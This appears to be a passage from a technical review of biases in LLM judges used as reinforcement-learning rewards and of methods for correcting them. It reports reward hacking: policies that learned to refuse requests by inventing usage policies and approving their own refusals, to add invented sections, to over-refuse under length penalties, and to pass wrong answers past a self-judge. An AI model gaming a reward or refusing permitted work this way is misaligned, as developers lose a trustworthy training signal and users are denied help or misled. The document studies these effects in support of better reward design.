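Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten LLMs judge sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared pool. When the judges didn't know which model had made each selection, their preference for their own disappeared. When the researchers added labels, judges scored selections labeled as their own higher and those labeled as another model's lower, regardless of which model had made them.

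Labels had the opposite effect in a study of prose. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that each medical judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, even when the authors' names were hidden. Revealing the names reduced this preference by about 8%. The two results are compatible if the preference in prose comes mostly from style, since the name may add little for a judge that already responds to style.

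*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews research on self-preference and describes the effect as real but small, varied and mostly due to style. One study in the review tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own text and nine marked it down. A policy might therefore move towards a judge's style or away from it, depending on the judge. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also found that style affects self-preference, as do the data used in the later stages of the judge's training.

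Fein and colleagues measured style as a number that a policy could change. For each response, they measured how likely a particular language model would be to write that text, compared with a panel of other models. A high number means the text is unusually typical of that model. They then correlated this number with each reward model's scores, using 4,800 responses and ten language models. The average correlation was weak, about 0.1 in either direction, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with the styles of some models.

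These figures support treating self-preference as a bias the policy can control. Fein and colleagues warn that a reward model that favours the style of its own base model may give a policy inflated rewards. GRPO cancels any reward increase shared by a whole group of responses, so a policy would learn from this bias if its responses varied in style, but not if it already wrote exactly like the judge.

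The judge may also influence more than visible style. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies acquired small traits through the scores of a judge built on their own model, but the effect was close to zero with two judges built on other models. It isn't clear that this would happen with ordinary training rewards.

### Appeals to authority and consensus

Like CALM, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tests for bandwagon bias by having software add a claim outside both answers. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labels the source of each answer and finds that judges prefer human sources to LLMs, and LLMs to unknown sources. In one of its tests, GPT-4o also favoured experts over other people.

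Such cues can outweigh direct evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that can inspect the result of a task themselves. In one example, two judges confirmed that a program had correctly moved all 200 rows of a database, but one of them had also read a false note from an expert "pre-screening" and gave the program a failing grade.

If a person wrote the note, or the software attached it at random, the policy couldn't exploit this bias. In a real pipeline, though, a pre-screening note would probably come from another model that had read the response. The policy could then influence the judge by changing its response in ways that change the note. It could exploit an automatic label such as "verified source" in the same way if the label depended on the response.

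A policy can also appeal to authority within its response. The source titles in the study by Zhao and colleagues did this, and judges rewarded them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that policies trained with reasoning judges learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. These responses scored well even with the stronger judge used as the gold standard. The invented rules worked as an appeal to authority, although the judges may also have been too willing to accept refusals.

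### Deciding a new case

Whether a policy can exploit a bias depends on the pipeline as well as the judge, and the name of the bias doesn't settle it. "Position bias" can mean a preference for the first answer, which a policy can't exploit when the slots are balanced, or a preference for the first option in a question, which it can. The following steps should settle most new cases:

1. **Find out what sets the cue.** Ask whether a different policy, given the same prompt, would make the cue more or less common. Include indirect routes, such as sorting answers by length or adding a label after reading the response. If the cue is a position in the prompt that the policy sees, ask whether the policy can choose what the judge finds there.
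2. **Look for an interaction.** If only the software sets the cue, measure how much the judge rewards length, citations and other features under each setting separately. If those values differ, balance the settings in training.
3. **Move the cue into the response.** If the original test placed a claim or label elsewhere in the judge's prompt, repeat it with the same words in the response, since the effect may be larger or smaller there.
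4. **Check what the policy already writes.** Measure how often the untrained policy produces the feature by itself, and how often it succeeds when asked.

The last step, as in the training runs of Wang and colleagues, indicates how soon a policy might find the bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, explains that a policy learns to earn whichever part of the reward it can. If the problems are too hard but putting a number in a box earns some reward, the policy learns to put wrong numbers in boxes.

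We can try the steps on a preference for recent sources. *The Silent Judge* found that judges favoured answers labelled as new (2025) over those labelled as old (1950). Swapping the two labels on a set of creative writing shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini's by 4%. The researchers wrote those labels, so a policy couldn't have changed them. But a policy can easily claim that its information is from this year, true or not, and many models already mention dates. A developer should therefore test the judge on responses that contain dates before treating this bias as harmless.

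## Adjusting the score for a feature, or hiding the feature from the judge

If a policy can control a bias feature, a developer can estimate how much score the feature earns and subtract that amount, or remove the feature from the text before the judge reads it. The estimate can become inaccurate during training because the policy's responses change. Removing the feature needs no estimate, but software can't always do it without also removing content that the judge needs.

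### Four ways to subtract a bonus

Researchers have mostly developed these corrections for trained reward models, but most of them work on any judge that returns a number. The simplest is a length penalty:

$$r'(y) = r(y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the response and $\alpha$ is a constant that the developer chooses. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested a penalty of 0.001 per character, a value they took from earlier work. With this penalty, a response loses half a point for every 500 extra characters. The penalty is the same whether length raises the judge's score a lot or hardly at all.

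Their own method lets the judge's scores set the size of the correction. They assume that each score is the sum of a calibrated reward and a bias that depends only on length, and they estimate the bias by local regression (LOESS):

1. Collect a large set of responses that the judge has already scored, and record the length of each.
2. To find the correction for a given length, take the responses closest to that length, for example the nearest third of the set.
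3. Fit a straight line to these points, giving more weight to the closest ones, and read off its value at the given length. This is the typical score for a response that long.
4. Reduce the weight of responses whose scores lie far from the fitted curve, and fit again a few times.
5. Subtract the typical score from the actual score.

Suppose a 300-token answer scores 7.0 and the typical score for that length is 6.5, while a 100-token answer scores 6.6 and the typical score for that length is 5.9. Subtracting the typical scores leaves 0.5 and 0.7, so the shorter answer now ranks higher.

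The method assumes that enough responses lie near every length, that the bias changes smoothly, and that longer responses are no better on average than shorter ones. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because some questions need long answers. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known winners, the correction raised the average score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points, compared with 2.18 for the length penalty. Huang and colleagues fitted the curve on the same 5,970 responses they corrected. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but in training the policy hasn't yet written the responses that will need correcting.

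They also trained policies with direct preference optimisation, and the corrected scores improved the results in all four combinations of policy and reward model. But the policies learned from pairs that the researchers had sampled, scored and corrected in advance, so the result doesn't show what happens when a policy keeps writing new responses for a corrected judge.

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal activations instead of its scores. They collect long and short responses to the same prompts and average the model's final-layer activations for each kind. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $u$, scaled to length 1, that roughly represents length. For any new response with activations $h$, they remove the part that lies along this direction:

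$$h' = h - (h\cdot u)\,u$$

The model then computes its score from $h'$. This method, a linear probe, needs access to the model's activations, so it can't correct a commercial judge that returns only text.

Length-controlled win rates apply a similar idea to benchmark results. Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto introduced them in 2024 for AlpacaEval. They fitted a statistical model that predicts each verdict partly from the difference in length between the two answers, then calculated the win rate it would predict if the lengths were equal. This doesn't fully remove the effect of length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when it was told to write longer or shorter answers. A win rate describes a whole model, so it can't serve as the reward for a single response, but software could subtract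 the fitted length term from each of the judge's scores.

### Where an estimate holds

A correction can be exact on the responses used to fit it and still let the policy raise its score by exploiting the feature. One reason is that the relation between length and score isn't linear. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that reward rose steeply with length among short responses, flattened among longer ones, and in some cases fell slightly among the longest.

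Suppose a judge's score rises by 0.002 per token up to 200 tokens and then stays level. If a developer fits a straight line to the scores of responses spread evenly between 0 and 400 tokens, its slope will be 0.001. Subtracting this line from the scores removes the correlation between score and length across these responses. But the corrected score still rises by 0.001 per token up to 200 tokens and falls by 0.001 per token after that, so it pushes the policy towards 200 tokens whatever the question.

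Local regression can fit a curved relationship between length and score, but only where it has data. If the longest scored response had 400 tokens and the policy starts to write 600-token responses, there are no nearby points to fit. A developer might hold the correction constant beyond 400 tokens, but if the judge continues to reward length there, the policy gets the full bonus for every token past 400.

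Mixing responses to different prompts causes another problem. The scores below are invented for a hypothetical judge that adds 0.2 points for every 100 tokens and scores answers to the hard question lower.

| Question | Length in tokens | Judge's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 100 | 5.0 |
| Easy | 200 | 5.2 |
| Hard | 300 | 4.9 |
| Hard | 400 | 5.1 |

A straight line fitted to all four points is flat, so the correction would subtract nothing. But GRPO compares responses only with others to the same prompt, and within each question the longer answer still scores 0.2 higher.

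Lamparth and colleagues found this problem in practice when they tested LOESS and the linear probe with best-of-N. For each prompt, they sampled 64 responses from the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and selected the one that a reward model scored highest. They fitted both corrections on one set of prompts and tested them on another, using five reward models. The prompts were general requests from AlpacaEval and school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

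With all the AlpacaEval prompts pooled, LOESS cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, the average size rose from 0.103 to 0.116 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.096 on GSM8K. The table gives the within-prompt correlations, where a positive number means the reward model favours longer responses.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval: none | AlpacaEval: LOESS | AlpacaEval: probe | GSM8K: none | GSM8K: LOESS | GSM8K: probe |
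| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.297 | 0.015 | −0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 0.030 | 0.146 | 0.001 |
| Skywork Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 0.022 | 0.112 | −0.007 |
| Skywork Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | −0.005 | 0.134 | −0.008 |
| Skywork Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | −0.024 | 0.074 | −0.013 |

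LOESS worked well for the older DeBERTa model, which had the strongest length bias. For the four newer models, it left a preference for shorter answers to general requests and longer answers to mathematics problems, so in training it could push a policy in opposite directions on different prompts. The probe did better, probably because it is built from long and short responses to the same prompt, and best-of-N and GRPO also compare responses to the same prompt.

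The effect on the chosen responses was small. Responses chosen with LOESS won between 48.2% and 51.2% of length-controlled comparisons with those chosen by the uncorrected reward model. The probe's choices won more than half of these comparisons for four reward models but only 46.2% for RM-RB2, which already slightly favoured shorter answers. On GSM8K, LOESS lowered the accuracy of RM-RB2's choices by 3.6 points and changed the other models' by at most 0.6. Best-of-64 is a weaker test of a correction than training is, because the policy never changes.

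### Moving from one feature to another

Even an exact correction for length can leave the policy exploiting another bias. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution* and derive it for Gaussian features.

Take length and expressed confidence, each with a standard deviation of 1 among the reference model's responses. Their correlation is −0.5, because a model that is unsure often writes more, adding hedges and qualifications. The judge gives $a = 1$ point per unit of length and $b = 0.6$ points per unit of confidence, and the KL penalty $\beta$ is 1. With correlation $\rho$, the drift formula for one feature becomes

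$$\Delta_{\text{length}} = \frac{a+\rho b}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{confidence}} = \frac{b+\rho a}{\beta}$$

Without a correction, length drifts by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and confidence by 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The table shows what happens as a developer reduces the reward for length.

| Reward per unit of length | Length drift | Confidence drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no correction) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.45 |
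| 0 (exact correction) | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| −1 (penalty twice too large) | −1.3 | 1.1 |

The judge's reward for confidence is 0.6 in every row. It had little effect at first because the reward for length favoured long, hedged answers. Without the length reward, the policy's answers become much more confident, and shorter than before training because confident answers tend to be short. An audit of the judge would correctly find that the length bias had disappeared and the confidence bias hadn't changed, but it would not detect the sixfold rise in confidence drift.

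A correction doesn't always have this effect. If length and confidence had a correlation of +0.5, an exact correction for length alone would reduce the length drift from 1.3 to 0.3 and the confidence drift from 1.1 to 0.6.

GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation within a group, which can make the negative case worse. If the responses in a group are equally good, the length correction reduces that standard deviation from 0.87 to 0.60, so the value of a unit of confidence after rescaling rises from 0.69 to 1.0.

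A correction can also reduce true quality. Suppose quality depends on an answer's completeness, and the judge correctly gives 1 point per unit of it. Suppose also that completeness has a correlation of 0.3 with length and none with confidence. Completeness then rises by 1.3 with the length reward and by 1.0 without it, because the length reward indirectly increased completeness even though length itself added nothing to quality.

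### A length penalty in training

Lamparth and colleagues looked for the same effect in real training runs. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on general requests, using one of the Skywork reward models and subtracting $\lambda$ points from its score per 100 tokens. They trained for 600 steps with four random seeds at each of three values of $\lambda$, and capped responses at 256 tokens.

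They asked the policy 1,000 TriviaQA questions before and after training. These questions call for short factual answers, and the policy had to state the probability that each of its answers was correct. Another LLM checked the policy's answers against the correct ones. They also tested the policy on MMLU, which is multiple-choice.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
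| Response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

At $\lambda = 8$, the policy became slightly more confident while getting many more answers wrong. The penalty caused these changes, since training without it hardly changed confidence or accuracy. The policy's rate of giving up correct answers when a user objected, a measure of sycophancy, did not change significantly.

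The evidence that accuracy fell is stronger than the evidence for why it fell. Confidence rose by 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, so it isn't obvious that optimizing for confidence caused the errors. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reward models favour confident answers, but they didn't measure whether this reward model gave more reward for confidence during their runs. Steady MMLU accuracy counts against a general loss of ability, though choosing a letter is a different task from recalling an answer. Results also varied a lot across the four seeds at $\lambda = 8$, with a 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy of 0.29 to 0.52. The experiments used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

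The size of the penalty also matters. At $\lambda = 4$, answers were about as long after training as before, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were within or close to the margin of error. The larger penalty made answers shorter than before training and did clear damage. This case resembles the bottom row of the two-feature table more than the exact correction. A developer who only wants to keep answers from growing longer may therefore run less risk than the headline result suggests, although four seeds are too few to rule out harm at $\lambda = 4$.

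In another experiment, Lamparth and colleagues used the same kind of penalty with a different reward model and three other policies. The penalised policies' win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining exploit was excessive refusal. They showed the refusals with examples and didn't compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalised policy, so this experiment is weaker evidence of substitution.

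### What refitting can fix

The penalties arguably did what the developers wanted, since each increase in the penalty made answers shorter in the GRPO runs. Length is also easy to measure, so a developer can watch the average during training and adjust the penalty to hold it steady. In the two-feature example, a penalty that left 0.3 points per unit of length would hold length steady, but confidence would still drift by 0.45, and the developer would notice only by measuring confidence too.

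Developers can also refit a correction as responses change. FiMi-RM, a method from Zhao, Cai and colleagues, fits a curve that predicts reward from length. It alternates every eight steps between updating the curve and training the reward model to give scores unrelated to the curve, so the curve follows the reward model as its bias changes. But the refitting happens while the reward model trains on a fixed set of human preferences, and it stops before any policy trains. Such a correction can still work while a policy changes. Lamparth and colleagues note that FiMi-RM raised length-controlled win rates and shortened answers in all seven reported settings, including GRPO, best-of-N and direct preference optimisation. But those tests didn't measure whether other features, such as confidence, drifted instead.

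A developer could go further and refit at every step on the policy's latest responses, using only differences between responses to the same prompt. This would solve the problem of unfamiliar lengths and stop differences between prompts from distorting the fit. GRPO already samples the groups of responses that such a fit needs.

Fitting a separate line for each prompt would be unreliable with few responses per prompt. Even if length and quality are unrelated, a straight line fitted to four responses will by chance remove a third of the variation in quality on average. With 64 responses, it removes less than 2%. A better design would estimate one slope from the differences between responses to the same prompt, pooled across a whole batch of prompts.

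When longer answers score higher, frequent refitting doesn't separate bias from real gains in quality. If the policy learns to add missing steps, quality and length will rise together, and the next fit will subtract part of the reward for the improvement. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test of two other length corrections, one that balanced the training data and one that split the reward model's output in two. Both weakened the link between reward and length but more than doubled the error rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

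Refitting also does not reduce substitution on its own, because the confidence drift of 0.6 already assumes an exact length correction. If a developer corrected both length and confidence to zero, neither would drift in the example. The policy might then exploit a feature that the developer hadn't listed, and reward models have many of these. One audit of the Skywork model from the GRPO runs found that it favoured 10 of 17 features that another LLM judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations from officials.

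### Hiding a feature from the judge

Software can transform each response before the judge reads it, rather than correct the score afterward. The reward becomes $J(x, T(y))$, where $T$ is the transformation. $T$ might strip markup, cut the response at a fixed length or rewrite it in a neutral style.

If two responses $y$ and $y'$ become the same text, the judge reads the same prompt both times and their expected rewards are equal. The reward terms in the formula for the best policy then cancel:

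$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}$$

For example, if the reference model is three times as likely to write a given answer with bold type as without it, the trained policy will be too. The equation involves no fitting, and it holds however strongly the judge is biased, even for responses that the policy hasn't yet learned to write. In this respect, an exact transformation is like swap-averaging, which removes the effect of order for every response.

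This is a deduction from the reward formula, not a result from training runs. A hidden feature can still become more common if it tends to accompany something the judge can see. Suppose 40% of the reference model's good answers have headings and 20% of its poor ones do. If training raises the share of good answers from 50% to 90%, the share with headings rises from 30% to 38%. It can't go above 40%, because headings themselves earn nothing.

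Hiding one feature doesn't prevent substitution either. If software could hide length completely, the length coefficient would be zero, and the policy would drift by −0.3 in length and 0.6 in confidence, just as it would after an exact subtraction. But hiding has the advantage of keeping the coefficient at zero as the policy changes.

### What leaks through and what gets lost

Stripping markup is the easiest transformation to do exactly, since a short program can delete heading symbols, bold markers and bullets. Some effects of formatting remain, though, because a heading becomes a short line of text and a bulleted list becomes a row of similar sentences. In Su's accidental case, the policy had learned to add headers and an invented "Key context" section, and its answers had become much longer. Stripping the markup would have removed the header symbols but not the extra section or the length.

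Stripping formatting also hides formatting that matters from the judge. If a user asks for a table, a judge reading plain text can't check that the table is well made, so the policy gets no reward for making it properly. Indentation in Python affects what the program does, so stripping it carelessly could make correct code look wrong. The stripping software should leave code alone, and a separate program can check whether a response follows a request for a particular format.

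Cutting a response at a fixed length before judging it only partly protects against length bias. If the judge reads only the first 300 tokens, the policy gains nothing by writing more, but a policy that averages 150 tokens can still raise its reward by writing longer responses, so their length may grow toward the limit. The judge also can't see mistakes after the cut, so the policy may learn to put its strongest material first and neglect the ending. Stopping the policy itself at the limit, as Lamparth and colleagues did at 256 tokens, at least ensures that the judge reads everything the policy wrote.

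A neutral rewrite can cover many more features. Another LLM rewrites each response as plain prose of roughly equal length, and the judge reads only that version. A good rewriter would remove blessings, self-praise, decorative headings and repeated points. But a rewriter makes mistakes, and each mistake leaves in place part of the bonus the judge gives these features.

Suppose the judge gives half a point for a closing blessing, the size of the bonus in most of the runs of Wang and colleagues, and the rewriter deletes 95% of blessings. The average bonus falls to 0.025. With $\beta$ at 0.04, training then multiplies the odds of a blessing by about 1.9, compared with about 270,000 without the rewriter. But training favours wordings that get through, so it may shift the policy towards ones the rewriter usually keeps. If half of the blessings survived, the odds would rise about 500-fold. A rewriter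 that performs well on ordinary responses may therefore perform worse on the trained policy's.

Confidence is harder to hide because it changes what an answer claims, as in "this is probably a virus" and "this is a virus." If a rewriter removes the hedges, the judge can't reward an accurate expression of doubt, but if it keeps them, the judge can still favor confident answers. Citations raise the same problem, since deleting them hides both useful sources and invented ones.

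The rewriter may also improve the answer. If it corrects a wrong date or fills in a missing step, the policy is rewarded for work it didn't do, and training puts less pressure on it to get such details right. A developer can check for this by giving the rewriter responses with known errors and counting how many it repairs. They can also check whether the rewriter hides a given feature by asking another model to guess from the rewritten text whether the original had it. Both checks need repeating during training because the policy's responses change.

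Zhao, Wang and Chen's two-step method for comparing answers with citations is a stricter kind of rewriting, because the final verdict depends only on a record of each answer's content. In training, it would add computation for every response the policy writes.

A developer can also give users the transformed text instead of the original. The judge and the user then read the same words, so the policy can't be rewarded for an answer that looks different to the user. This suits plain-text products, where nobody needs the markup. If a rewriter produces the text, users would also receive its mistakes, and the developer would have to pay for an extra model call on every answer after training ends.

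## Prompts, bias detectors, references and juries

Besides subtracting a bonus from the judge's score or hiding a feature from its input, developers can try to make the judge itself less biased by rewording its prompt, adding a second check, giving it a trusted answer or adding more judges. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from fixed sets of responses, but researchers have also trained models with juries, stronger judges and judges that work out their own answer.

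### Warning the judge, or asking it to check itself

A bias-aware prompt warns the judge about a named bias before it gives a verdict. In self-debiasing, the judge analyses its own verdict for signs of a named bias, then decides again with that analysis in its prompt. Both methods work on any judge that takes a prompt, and neither needs labelled examples.

Yin and colleagues tested both on Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B, with 500 examples for each of seven biases. They built three of the tests themselves by adding invented citations, assertive phrasing or professional formatting to a wrong answer. The right answer was plain, except in the confidence test, where it was hedged. The table shows how often the three judges, on average, chose the right answer or, for answer order, kept the same verdict when the answers were swapped. The last column is for a separate bias detector.

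| Bias | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-critique | Separate detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 88.5% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Formatting | 94.7% | 94.1% | 97.1% | 92.5% |
| Confidence | 94.7% | 97.1% | 97.3% | 94.0% |
| Authority | 67.0% | 82.7% | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| Sentiment | 83.8% | 86.0% | 87.2% | 86.0% |
| Bandwagon | 91.3% | 93.9% | 95.5% | 93.5% |
| Answer order | 83.7% | 85.3% | 85.9% | 72.9% |

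The warnings helped most with authority bias, where the judges had been weakest. They did not measurably help with length or formatting. All three judges became less accurate on formatting and two became less accurate on length, though by no more than one percentage point. A policy can easily change both features, so a developer who relied on warnings would leave two of the most likely hacks in place.

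Self-critique did better on both, and raised Gemma's accuracy on length from 76.4% to 91.6%. On authority, it did worse than a warning in advance. With the ordinary prompt, Claude chose the wrong answer in 106 of the 500 authority examples. Self-critique corrected 28 of them, and the warning corrected 62. In its critiques, Claude typically recognised that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still reported no bias because the answer was relevant to the question.

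The critique also works better for length and authority when it names the right bias. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude only whether "any systematic bias" had influenced its verdict, its accuracy rose by 0.8 points instead of 4.6 on length, and by 2.0 points instead of 5.6 on authority. The general question worked as well as the specific one for order and sentiment. Giving Claude definitions of all seven biases, without saying which one applied, recovered most of the gain on length and all of it on authority. A developer can therefore list every known bias, but under bias substitution a policy moves towards features that nobody has listed.

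A judge can be highly accurate on these tests and still be biased. Suppose it gives a right answer two points more than a wrong one and adds half a point for confident phrasing. It will choose the right answer every time, so its accuracy will be 100%. But once a policy usually answers correctly, two correct responses that differ only in tone will score half a point apart, and GRPO will reinforce the confident one. Claude's 99.0% accuracy on the confidence test with the ordinary prompt is compatible with a bonus of this kind.

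Yin and colleagues did not train a policy against either method. A warning or critique would most likely shrink the bias coefficient but leave it above zero, because the judge still reads the whole response and anything in it can affect the score. In Wang and colleagues' runs, a smaller bonus delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it. Training would also favour any wording that the warning fails to catch. If the judge is warned about invented citations, for example, the policy might learn to mention "long clinical experience" instead.

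### A separate model that looks for bias

*Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate model, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, as the critic. The detector reads the answers, the judge's verdict and the judge's name, then writes an analysis that ends with a yes or no on whether the verdict is biased. If the answer is yes, the judge decides again with the analysis in its prompt. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a set number of rounds.

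To train the detector, they made biased copies of question sets, one for each of four biases. For length, they cut the correct answer to a maths problem down to its final number, so it was about 2 tokens long, compared with 139 for the wrong answer. They labelled a verdict biased if the judge had been right on the original pair and wrong on the altered one. Another reasoning model then wrote an explanation for each verdict, and they kept the roughly 1,670 explanations that reached the correct label.

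A bias detector with eight billion parameters raised the accuracy of eight judges by 18.5% on average. Without the detector, the length change turned 31.3% of their verdicts from right to wrong. The figures for sentiment, order and bandwagon were between 12% and 15%.

Yin and colleagues found that these gains carried over poorly. On the three biases it had not trained on, the detector lowered accuracy in five of the nine combinations of judge and bias. It also made all three judges less consistent when the answers were swapped, even though it had trained on order bias, and Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%. The researchers did not retrain the detector, but they expect that a version trained on the new biases would do better. Order bias doesn't require a detector, because swap-averaging removes it without any fitting.

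If the detector were part of a training reward, it would have the same weakness as any correction fitted to a fixed set of examples. The reward would also depend on both the judge and the detector, so training could favour responses that the detector misreads. Yang, Bao and colleagues report gains for judges on fixed sets, which can't show how soon a policy would find such responses.

### Nine strategies on five judges

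A method can make a judge agree more often with people and also strengthen a bias that a policy can exploit. The evidence comes from Soumik's comparison of nine strategies. One of them, a combined strategy, asks the judge for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, judges each pair in both orders, and calls a tie if the two verdicts disagree.

The table shows how five judges behaved with an ordinary prompt and with the combined strategy. Agreement is measured against human preferences on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions. The formatting score is the share of verdicts for a markdown version minus the share for a plain version of the same content, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always chose markdown. The length score works in the same way for a short answer and an expanded version that was nearly three times as long on average but added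 no new facts.

| Judge | Formatting, ordinary prompt | Length, ordinary prompt | Length, combined strategy | Agreement, ordinary prompt | Agreement, combined strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 0.14 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
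| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.28 | 65.0% | 65.7% |

The combined strategy significantly raised agreement for Claude, Flash and Llama. It also moved four of the five judges towards the longer answer. Claude went from mildly preferring the shorter answer to mildly preferring the longer one. Each length score rests on only 50 pairs, so the smaller changes could be chance, but GPT-4o's rise from −0.04 to 0.28 is less likely to be. No strategy reduced the preference for length in every judge. Soumik recalculated the length scores in the current version of the paper because the original ones had partly measured the longer answer's position.

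Formatting bias was much larger than order bias, which was at most 0.04 for any judge. Asking for reasoning before the verdict reduced formatting bias most consistently, but still left scores of 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.49 for Claude. Some of this preference could be justified if markdown is easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. This human baseline is weak because it rests on two people and 30 pairs, and the two agreed on only 53% of them.

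With most of these judges, a policy could raise its reward by adding markdown, though the gain would depend on the prompts. Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the markdown version every time on maths questions, but Claude had no preference on creative writing. A developer who tested the judge on stories could therefore miss a bias that would shape the policy's answers to technical questions.

The small order scores should also be read with care, because they come from pairs of identical answers. On MT-Bench, judging each pair in both orders raised Llama's ties from 14 to 67 of the 400 pairs. Many of its verdicts must therefore have depended on the order, or changed from one call to the next, even though it favoured neither position overall. The extra ties can help on a benchmark like MT-Bench, where people called 24% of the pairs ties.

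Judging in both orders lowered accuracy on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. Accuracy fell from 83.5% to 76.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 73.4% to 62.3% for GPT-4o and from 66.5% to 60.0% for Llama. The drops for Claude and Flash were smaller and not significant. This method turned correct verdicts into ties, which LLMBar counts as errors. In training, a tie earns ½ instead of 0, so the better answer would get a weaker reward. Soumik tested judges on fixed pairs and trained no policy.

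### A reference answer in the prompt

When the judge's prompt includes the correct answer, the judge only has to decide whether the response agrees with it. But the judge still reads the whole response, and the rest of the text can affect that decision. Su's hacked policy learned to write its headers and made-up sections while training with a judge that had the correct answer in its prompt. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* also found that judges in reference-based training settings could wrongly approve text with no real content.

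If the answer is a number or a short name, software can extract it from the response and compare it with the reference, without a judge. For an essay, a reference is only one of many good answers, so the judge has to compare two different texts, and its preferences for length, tone and formatting still affect the verdict.

### Making the judge answer first

Many tasks have a checkable answer but no reference. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a policy on such a task. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each grade-school maths problem in a sample from GSM8K and judged them itself. It then trained by direct preference optimisation on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. After two rounds, the share of answers the judge passed on 1,319 test problems had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20.

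Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the policy answer without reasoning first. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, so a policy that is usually right can gain little by hacking the judge. When the policy could reason step by step, its accuracy was 0.84 and the gap was only 0.09. In a control run that rewarded exact matches with the correct answer, the judge's pass rate didn't inflate and accuracy rose by three points, so the judge's reward had caused the hacking.

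After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average than before, and they were tidy but contained arithmetic errors. The policy hadn't learned a surface style, so stripping markup or penalising length would not have helped.

Zhou then changed how the judge decided. The table shows the share of the trained policy's wrong answers that the same judge accepted.

| How the judge decides | Wrong answers accepted | Test problems |
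| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores the answer it sees | 90.6% | 1,319 |
| Follows an instruction to solve the problem itself and reject if uncertain | 71.9% | 128 |
| Writes down its own answer, then compares | 1.2% | 128 |
| Solves the problem without seeing the response, then compares | 1.0% | 1,319 |

The judge could solve 93% of these problems, but it didn't use that ability when instructed to, and its verdict followed the response in the prompt. Zhou shows this with a simple bound. A judge that works out its answer independently and accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. It therefore can't accept wrong answers more often than it makes mistakes on those problems, which here was about 7% of the time. The actual acceptance rate was 71.9%, about ten times that limit.

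A judge that solves the problem without seeing the response, then compares, gives the reward

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a(y) = a_J(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $a(y)$ is the final answer in the response and $a_J(x)$ is the judge's own answer to the prompt. The response affects the reward only through $a(y)$. Two responses with the same final answer earn the same reward whatever their length, tone or formatting, just as if software had hidden everything else from the judge. An instruction to ignore a feature has no such effect, because the judge's score remains a function of the whole text.

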